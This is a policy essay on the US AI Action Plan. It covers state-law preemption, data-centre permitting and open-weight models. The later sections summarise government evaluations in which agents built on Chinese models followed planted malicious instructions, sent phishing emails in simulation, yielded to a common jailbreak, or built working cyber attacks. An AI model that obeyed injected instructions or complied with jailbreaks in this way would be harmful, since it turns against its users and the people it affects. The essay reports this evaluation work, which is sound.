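Wanting to stay ahead of China doesn't explain the plan's biosecurity policy. The White House wants every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This puts a burden on American laboratories, and the "malicious actors" it is meant to stop could be terrorists with no connection to any rival state. A simpler explanation is that Ball already believed in screening. Before he entered government, he praised the Biden administration's 2024 DNA screening rules on Labenz's podcast, and he later helped to rewrite them. When colleagues were surprised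 that the plan contained ideas that Biden's officials had also held, he told them it was like being surprised that both parties believe in interest rates.

The race argument explains most of the security provisions, and the beliefs of the man who drafted the plan help explain the rest. Calling these provisions "concessions" is misleading, because the AI companies gave up very little. Safeguards are easy to defend as part of a race when they help the armed forces trust their software or help officials see what China will have next year. It would be harder to defend making an American company delay the release of a model, and the plan has no safeguard that does so. As Transformer pointed out, the White House wants an "ecosystem" for evaluating AI models but doesn't require companies to evaluate theirs.

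## Removing rules: state AI laws and data-centre permits

The plan first recommends removing rules. On page 3, the White House writes that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. It tells agencies to keep AI-related federal money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but not to interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent" laws. The plan defines neither word, so officials would have to decide which laws are burdensome and which are prudent.

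### What the plan asks agencies to do

The funding condition applies to discretionary programmes, in which Congress sets the purpose of the money and an agency chooses who gets it. The plan directs the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal spending, to make sure that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and give less where the state's rules might make that particular grant less effective. Suppose the Department of Agriculture had money for AI tools that advise farmers on pesticides, and one state required a year of testing before anyone could use them. The department could reasonably spend the money elsewhere, but it would have no such reason to penalise a state for banning deepfakes of election candidates. The plan also directs agencies to stay within existing law, which limits what they can do because the Constitution gives Congress the power to attach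 conditions to federal money.

The plan gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, the vaguer task of evaluating whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. If they did, the FCC could argue that federal communications law overrides them. But an AI model is not obviously a telephone service or a broadcaster, so the commission would first have to find a state rule that conflicts with something it regulates.

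The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The plan asks for a review of investigations the FTC opened under President Biden, and of its past orders and settlements, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". This review covers the FTC's own actions, not state laws. Trump did not give the FTC a role against state laws until December 2025.

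The White House does not mention China in this part of the plan. It justifies the whole section by the need to "maintain global leadership in AI", without naming any rivals.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate rejected a much blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had championed it as part of Trump's big tax and spending bill. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025) describes how Cruz kept changing it. One version required states to comply to get their share of a $42 billion rural broadband programme. When the Senate's parliamentarian told him to rewrite that, he offered access to a new $500 million fund instead. On 25 June, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, complained that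 new wording still held the $42 billion "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where country musicians had won a state law against AI copies of their voices. The two senators nearly agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn then pulled out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1, after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025.

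The margin understates support for the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to delete it after his deal collapsed, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the entire budget bill. Cruz thought the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

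Supporters of the moratorium had used the race argument throughout. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the moratorium a matter of national security, needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, said the United States was in a global race with "countries like China" and should not burden its companies with conflicting state rules. After the moratorium failed, Cruz listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium", along with California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". He did not mention that most Republican governors had written to Congress to oppose it.

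The plan did not go as far as Cruz had wanted. It kept the idea of withholding money but dropped the ban, and it added the assurance about prudent laws. Trump went further at the launch, calling for "one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states", according to *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025), an NPR story from Spokane Public Radio. The plan does not ask Congress for such a standard.

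### Executive Order 14365

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. That failed in early December, and on 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In its first section, Trump argues that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, and that excessive state regulation "thwarts this imperative".

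Neither the order nor the plan's section on red tape mentions China, but officials did at the signing ceremony. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that "it is pass/fail versus China" and that "we have the lead, we've got to maintain it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Trump said that "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi", and that the United States had to be unified too, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025).

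The order went further than the plan. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also directed the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose whatever remained of their broadband money after they had paid for building networks. The commerce department also had to issue a notice describing how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens the broadband programme, but was not asked to find out whether it does.

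The order also dropped the plan's link between a state's AI law and a particular grant. Under the plan, an agency could give a state less money if its AI rules made that grant less effective. Under the order, agencies consider whether they can make grants conditional on states not passing conflicting AI laws, so a road safety grant could, in principle, depend on how a state regulates chatbots. A state that already has a conflicting law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the money.

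The FCC now had to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones. The FTC had to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs". The theory is that if a state makes a company alter an accurate answer, for example to avoid treating groups of people differently, it forces the company to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. The company could not obey both laws, so the federal one would win. Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". He wrote that it "may even force AI models to produce false results". This step is weak because Colorado's law was mainly about AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, where the output is often a better or worse judgement about an applicant rather than a true answer that the state could falsify.

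The final text was milder than a draft leaked in November. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, found that the White House had added exceptions to its proposal to Congress, which would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. Even with these exceptions, Republican governors including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas were at odds with Trump over the order, according to Bloomberg Government.

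### What happened to the order in 2026

An executive order can direct federal officials, but it can't repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws by statute, an agency can sometimes do so by a regulation that a statute allows, and a court can strike them down. Trump's order started work on all three routes, but none had produced a general override by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who argued at every stage that the administration lacked the power it claimed.

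According to the Wilson Center, the Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In May, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), a survey of federal AI policy by the law firm K&L Gates, still judged the execution of the preemption strategy "incomplete". The FTC published a draft of its statement on 1 July, almost four months after Trump's deadline. According to the draft, federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

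By then Colorado had replaced the law in question. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued the state over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature rewrote the law, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. The new law mostly requires companies to notify people, and EPIC said that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". This is the clearest case of a state giving way, though the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was already under way. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it in 2025, before the order existed.

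The White House also put direct political pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). States kept legislating. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) describes the main trends as a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and more agreement between the parties. Trump had promised to leave the first two subjects alone, so the shift suggests that the order influenced states even without a court ruling, although worries about children and electricity bills were growing anyway.

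### The proposal to Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the legislative proposal that the order had called for. It asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", grants for small businesses, and more technical expertise in the national security agencies so that they can understand what frontier models can do.

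Under the proposal, states would keep their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting children and consumers, and they would still decide where data centres can go and how their own police and schools use AI. But they could not regulate the development of AI because, in the National Law Review's summary, it is "inherently interstate" and has implications for foreign policy and national security. States also could not act against the national strategy for "global AI dominance". That would make the race argument part of the legal test for whether a state law is valid.

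EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In Congress, the first full bill text that MultiState found came from Blackburn, who had blocked the moratorium. The bill covers consumer safety, children, the liability of online platforms and intellectual property, which is much more than the minimal standard the White House wanted.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a narrower attempt. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group quoted in the article complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three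 areas: telling the public about risks, hiring outside auditors and reporting incidents. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

In September, after warnings from the heads of AI companies, House Speaker Mike Johnson cited China in opposing a different proposal, to slow down AI development itself. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", he said in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), because "we will lose our edge to China". He also said that if the companies wanted to slow down, they should. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a slowdown would have the same effect on America's edge whether Congress or the companies chose it. Johnson's real objection seems to be to government ordering a slowdown, which he would presumably oppose even without competition from China.

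### After the midterms

In November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, in a count that omits a few seats. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

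On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Most preemption proposals instead set a ceiling, so that no state can demand more than Congress does. Deciding which laws are stricter would be hard when one state requires audits and another requires faster reports of accidents. A floor would also not achieve what Cruz and Trump wanted from preemption, since a company would still face different rules in California and Texas.

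The Democrats take over in January 2027, but they can't pass such a law alone. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must get past a president who wants light regulation and can veto it, and sees this as a chance for a modest compromise. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. As of early December 2026, no federal law overrode state AI laws, and the most likely way to get one was therefore a bargain between Trump and people who want stricter rules than he does.

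### From a race to a ban on state rules

Officials usually moved from "we are in a race" to "states should not regulate" within a sentence or two. The second claim follows from the first only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter in the race with China, and if the harm from that delay outweighs the protection the laws provide.

The usual evidence is the number of state bills. "We have over 1,000 bills going through state legislatures to regulate AI", David Sacks said when Trump signed the order, adding that over 100 had passed and that a quarter of them were in California, New York and Illinois. Hendrix calls the claim "much repeated but disputed". Even if it is accurate, it counts proposals, and a bill that dies in committee places no requirements on developers. On Sacks's own figures, only about one in ten had become law. The count also gives a rule on deepfakes in political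 advertising the same weight as a rule on how companies train frontier models. In the order, Trump gives no estimate of how much time or money anyone has lost because of state laws.

In testimony in May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with 50 different sets of regulation. The order puts more weight on start-ups, which can't afford a legal department. That concern is plausible, but its importance depends on what winning the race means. The companies competing with Chinese laboratories to build the strongest model spend billions on computing power, so extra legal costs are small for them. Start-ups matter more if winning means getting AI into wide use, in places such as clinics and warehouses. But the plan attributes slow adoption partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards, and some state laws might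 help with both.

Bessent's remark also weakens the case a little, because if the United States has the lead, it kept that lead while states were passing the 100 laws Sacks complained of. The best reply is that many of those laws were new or not yet in effect, so their harmful effects would come later. That could be true, and researchers could measure it in a few years.

A better argument for a national rule is that one state's law can affect people in other states. A developer usually builds one model for the whole country, so if California sets the strictest rule, people in Ohio get a model built to Californian requirements that nobody in Ohio voted for. The order makes this point when it accuses states of regulating beyond their borders, and the March framework repeats it. The argument is serious, but it has little to do with China and doesn't settle whether the national rule should be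 strict or lax.

Trump conceded as much at the signing, when he said companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval" and "Frankly, you can have disapproval too, but it's one source." A powerful federal regulator that could block dangerous models would meet that demand. The administration wanted a standard that was minimal as well as single, and the comparison with China supports only a single standard. China does regulate AI, and a company there has to pass a government security assessment before it can offer most chatbots to the public. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* quotes Trump as saying that China "has a central source of approval" and then, "I don't think they have any approval. They just go and build". He may have been thinking of power stations, where the second claim is more accurate.

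Opponents mostly argued that states were protecting people and Congress was not, rather than arguing about China. Blackburn said that states were "the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space". Forty state attorneys general called the moratorium "irresponsible", and more than 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against it. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Sanders, who led the Republican governors' letter, also objected on the grounds of states' rights.

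Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, told StateScoop that he might have accepted a moratorium if it came with good federal rules to replace the state ones, but that removing all the rules in return for a promise of future action was "completely unreasonable". He also predicted that the moratorium proposal would return. The March framework partly meets his objection by proposing some federal protections. But in 2025 the administration was asking states to give up their laws for nothing in return. Its main reason for not waiting was the race with China, though a race that lasts for years leaves plenty of time to write the federal rules first.

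### Electricity and permits

The plan's argument about competing with China is stronger on infrastructure. The plan contrasts stagnant American energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid, which is the only direct comparison between the two countries that it uses to support a domestic policy.

The claim about China is right. In 2024, China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity and the United States about 4,300, according to the two governments' statistics. At the end of that year, China had about 3,350 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States had roughly 1,300. China added more than 400 gigawatts during the year, while American developers added about 50. By the end of 2025, China's capacity was close to 3,900 gigawatts.

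The claim that American capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s" is wrong as written, since generating capacity has more than doubled since then. However, the amount of electricity the country produced barely grew between about 2007 and the early 2020s, because factories closed and appliances became more efficient. American utilities therefore had little recent practice at expanding quickly when demand from data centres began to rise. Comparing national totals also favours China, which has four times as many people, and the United States still generates far more electricity per person. But a company that wants to train a large model needs a lot of new power in one place within a year or two, so the rate of building matters more to it than the average per person.

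The AI Action Plan presents the speed at which China is adding generating capacity as a warning. Most of what China added in 2024 was solar and wind, which the plan's section on the grid does not mention. That section proposes keeping old power stations open, getting more out of existing power lines, and connecting "reliable, dispatchable" sources, meaning plants that operators can turn on when needed. It names geothermal energy, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion.

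The plan blames much of the American delay on environmental permits. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before building, funding or permitting it. A full study can take years. The plan's main remedy is the "categorical exclusion". An agency decides in advance that a certain kind of action normally has no significant effect on the environment, and can then approve such actions without the full study or even a shorter assessment. The White House wants new exclusions for data centres, and wants agencies to use those that other agencies already have.

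The plan also proposes looking into a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres. Developers normally need permission to fill in wetlands or streams. A nationwide permit grants it in advance to anyone who meets certain conditions, and the White House wants this one to apply without developers having to notify the government before construction. Other recommendations would loosen rules under the Clean Air Act and the law on cleaning up toxic waste, and open federal land to data centres and their power plants. The plan would also add one restriction, a ban on using equipment from foreign adversaries in this infrastructure.

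Trump turned much of this into Executive Order 14318, one of the three he signed on launch day. He presented them as a use of federal power to make the country an "AI export powerhouse", according to Nextgov's *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI* (2025). The order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power lines, plants and factories that serve them. It directs agencies to presume that federal loans or grants don't by themselves bring a project under NEPA if they cover less than half the cost. It also steers projects towards FAST-41, a process Congress created in 2015. FAST-41 doesn't waive any environmental law, but it requires agencies to agree on a joint timetable and post it on a public website, where anyone can see which agencies are late.

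According to the Wilson Center's audit, by 27 August 2026 the order had brought two data-centre projects into FAST-41, an expansion by the company QTS in Richmond and the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio. The Department of Energy had chosen four federal sites for a first round of data centres, from a list of 16 it had drawn up in April 2025, before the plan existed. At one of them, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the government had picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease, which still needed safety reviews and permits. Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Environmental Protection Agency also started a group in December 2025 to advise companies with permit problems.

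The Wilson Center found no evidence that permits had become faster, and attributes this to how hard it has become to build anything in the United States. That is a fair explanation after thirteen months, since few power projects go from permit to operation in that time. Federal permits may also not be the main obstacle. NEPA applies only when a federal agency is involved, so a company that builds on private land with its own money often needs no federal review. It may still wait years for a grid connection. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered all six of the regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, and the Department of Energy had announced about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines. The audit found no evidence that either measure had shortened the wait.

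States and towns can also block data centres. Trump's order of December 2025 exempts most state laws on data-centre infrastructure from the preemption he wanted Congress to enact, and the March framework leaves zoning to the states. Yet these rules are the most likely to delay construction, an area where the plan compares the United States unfavourably with China. The administration was inconsistent in fighting hardest over rules for AI models, where it had little evidence of delay, while leaving the states most of their power over land and electricity. It probably did so for political reasons, since voters in both parties were angry about their electricity bills.

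### What the public would choose

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project put a similar choice to just over 3,100 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, shortly before Congress took up the moratorium on state AI laws. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the project to help the United States compete with China in technology. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, with large majorities among both Democrats and Republicans, and 9 per cent chose speed.

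The question did not mention China, and naming a rival might have led some people to favour faster development. It probably would not have changed most answers, because about four in five respondents to the same survey already said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people must therefore have wanted both a US lead and rules on AI. The survey could not show how much delay they would accept, or whether they wanted the rules to come from their state or from Washington.

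## Open-weight models

The White House takes much the same hands-off approach to open-weight models as to regulation. The plan leaves the decision to release a model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer", and calls on the government to create a "supportive environment" for developers who release them.

### What the plan offers

The White House gives four reasons for wanting more open models. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on the company that made it. Businesses and government offices with data they can't send to an outside supplier can run the models on their own machines. Academics need a model's weights, and often its training data, for rigorous experiments. Finally, open models would have geostrategic value if they became world standards.

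The first three reasons apply to a model from any country. A bank running Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its own servers need not send any more customer data to China than one running an American model. Only the fourth reason requires the model to be American, and it is the only one related to the race with China.

The plan lists five actions, none of which would produce an open model. The first is to improve the financial market for computing power. Companies that want a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with big cloud providers. The White House wants spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, to make computing power affordable for start-ups and universities. Two more actions concern the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers, models and data. The fourth is the national research strategy. Under the fifth,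 the only one that mentions open models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, would bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

These measures are modest for something with geostrategic value. A start-up that gets cheaper computing power can use it to train a closed model. A small business that takes the government's advice to try an open model may well pick a Chinese one, since by 2026 the best ones were Chinese.

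### Chinese models in American companies

Open models became part of the race with China in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a very capable model that was free to download. By September, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent, according to CAISI. Other Chinese families of open models include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Few companies own enough hardware to run a model of that size.

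In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. Two House committees cited the remark when they opened an investigation in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They also looked at the delivery company DoorDash and at Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the three companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

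The most recent adoption figure comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can use many models. In October 2026 its three most popular models, measured in tokens, were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That put China ahead on OpenRouter by the measure of winning that Krishnan had proposed. But OpenRouter attracts people who shop around for models, and its figures leave out the many companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

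Download counts aren't a much better measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, or download it every night for an automated test. A company can also adapt a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside another product, which is one reason the committees found much of the use hard to track.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee published their report on 20 November 2026. In the foreword, their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

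The comparison is only partly right. The chairmen write that replacing an AI model can take months, whereas removing the telephone equipment took years. Beijing can't switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded. But a customer who wants the next version depends on the developer, and the chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They add that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Xi Jinping called for open source in a July 2026 speech, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

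### American alternatives

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years, in August 2025, two weeks after the White House published the plan. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it also compared how often people had downloaded various models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in the first month after release. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1, the model that had caused the alarm, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss must have had more than twice as many as R1.

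In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven, although gpt-oss is much smaller than either.

By November 2026, American open-weight models also included Meta's Muse Glimmer, Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines, and Nvidia's Nemotron family, which predates the plan. The House committees concluded that the United States still had no open model that could compete on both price and performance. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the country relied on frontier models for its lead in AI and may now be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

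### CAISI's first tests

The plan called for CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship, but CAISI has tested them for much more. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. On software engineering and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One of the American models also cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

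The differences in security were larger. CAISI ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, and planted malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. When requests used a common "jailbreak", wording meant to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious ones, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

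Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's summary was that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That is fair for GPT-5, but a customer who needs an open model can't choose GPT-5, which is closed, and would have had to compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss. DeepSeek was ahead on most of those capability tests. The jailbreak result matters less for crime than it seems to, since a criminal can download an open model and remove its safeguards altogether, and is more important to an honest company that wants to offer the model to the public.

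CAISI's censorship results depend heavily on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and they were even less censored in Spanish and Arabic. An American company with English-speaking customers would therefore rarely encounter the heaviest censorship.

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and also found mixed results. One Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights and described the evidence. CAISI's 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no results on censorship, the subject the plan directed CAISI to study.

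### How far behind?

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, it used a method from school exams called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Comparing V4 Pro's score with those of earlier American models puts it close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

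DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to DeepSeek reporting different tests. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and some of them are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. The cost comparison had reversed since 2025, with V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI considered comparable.

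CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI rated it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at that time. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI compared it with two models on general sale, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The scores below are rounded percentages.

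| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 21 | not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software; public) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
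| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

The last two tests show hardly any gap because nearly every model gets nearly everything right. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as GPT-5.5. A figure such as "six months" is therefore an average over very different tests, and it would change if CAISI dropped the mathematics tests or added more hacking tests. CAISI also assumes that each model has one general ability, but judging by the table, Chinese developers seem to have caught up much faster in some skills than in others.

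In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House offered one explanation for this pattern. It accused foreign developers of training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones without permission, a practice called distillation. It wrote that the resulting models match the originals on "select benchmarks" but do not match their full performance. The difference between results on the public and private software tests fits that explanation, although PortBench may simply be harder.

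Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) disputes this. In its test, GLM-5.1, an earlier model, outperformed Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai had allegedly distilled, at finding and exploiting real security flaws. Dualuse had discovered these flaws itself, including one at a large American bank. This was a single private test, but a developer could not have trained for it.

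GLM-5.2 was also more secure than DeepSeek's models were in 2025. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded, though when CAISI used software to search for new attacks, it found working ones sooner than it did for closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack without saying that the purpose was malicious.

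CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models when it measured their abilities, so ordinary customers get somewhat less capability than the table shows. It also ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warns that the developers' online services might give different results, especially on security.

CAISI carried out the last of the three assessments jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21 per cent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points mean little. Kimi K3 did not take full control of a target in any of its 41 tries, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network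 that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institutes concluded only that the model can attack small, poorly protected companies once somebody has given it access to their networks.

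### What released weights give away

Developers can't recall weights after releasing them. The House committees put the cost of removing a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Nobody can impose that condition on people who have their own copy of the weights.

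Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, which it had trained in security work. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. In September, according to the House committees, an American developer found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A two-week delay gives defenders only a little time to fix their software.

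The committees also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker may have succeeded without it, but critics of open weights had predicted this kind of misuse.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too, and that American restraint would not take any Chinese model off the internet. If the United States offers no good open model, companies that want one will use Qwen or Kimi. The House chairmen agree. They want the government to give American developers of open models access to federal computers and to direct agencies to use their products, which they think would give private customers more confidence.

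Their own evidence makes this advice harder to follow than they admit. An American open model would have to be about as capable as GLM-5.3 to win customers back from it, and criminals could strip its safeguards just as cheaply. If it was no better at hacking than the Chinese models already available, it would add little to the danger. But if American companies won the market with a clearly better model, they would also be giving that model to China's laboratories and the world's criminals. Developers could perhaps avoid this by making open models that are good at customer service and bad at hacking, though that is difficult because both draw on the same skill at writing software.

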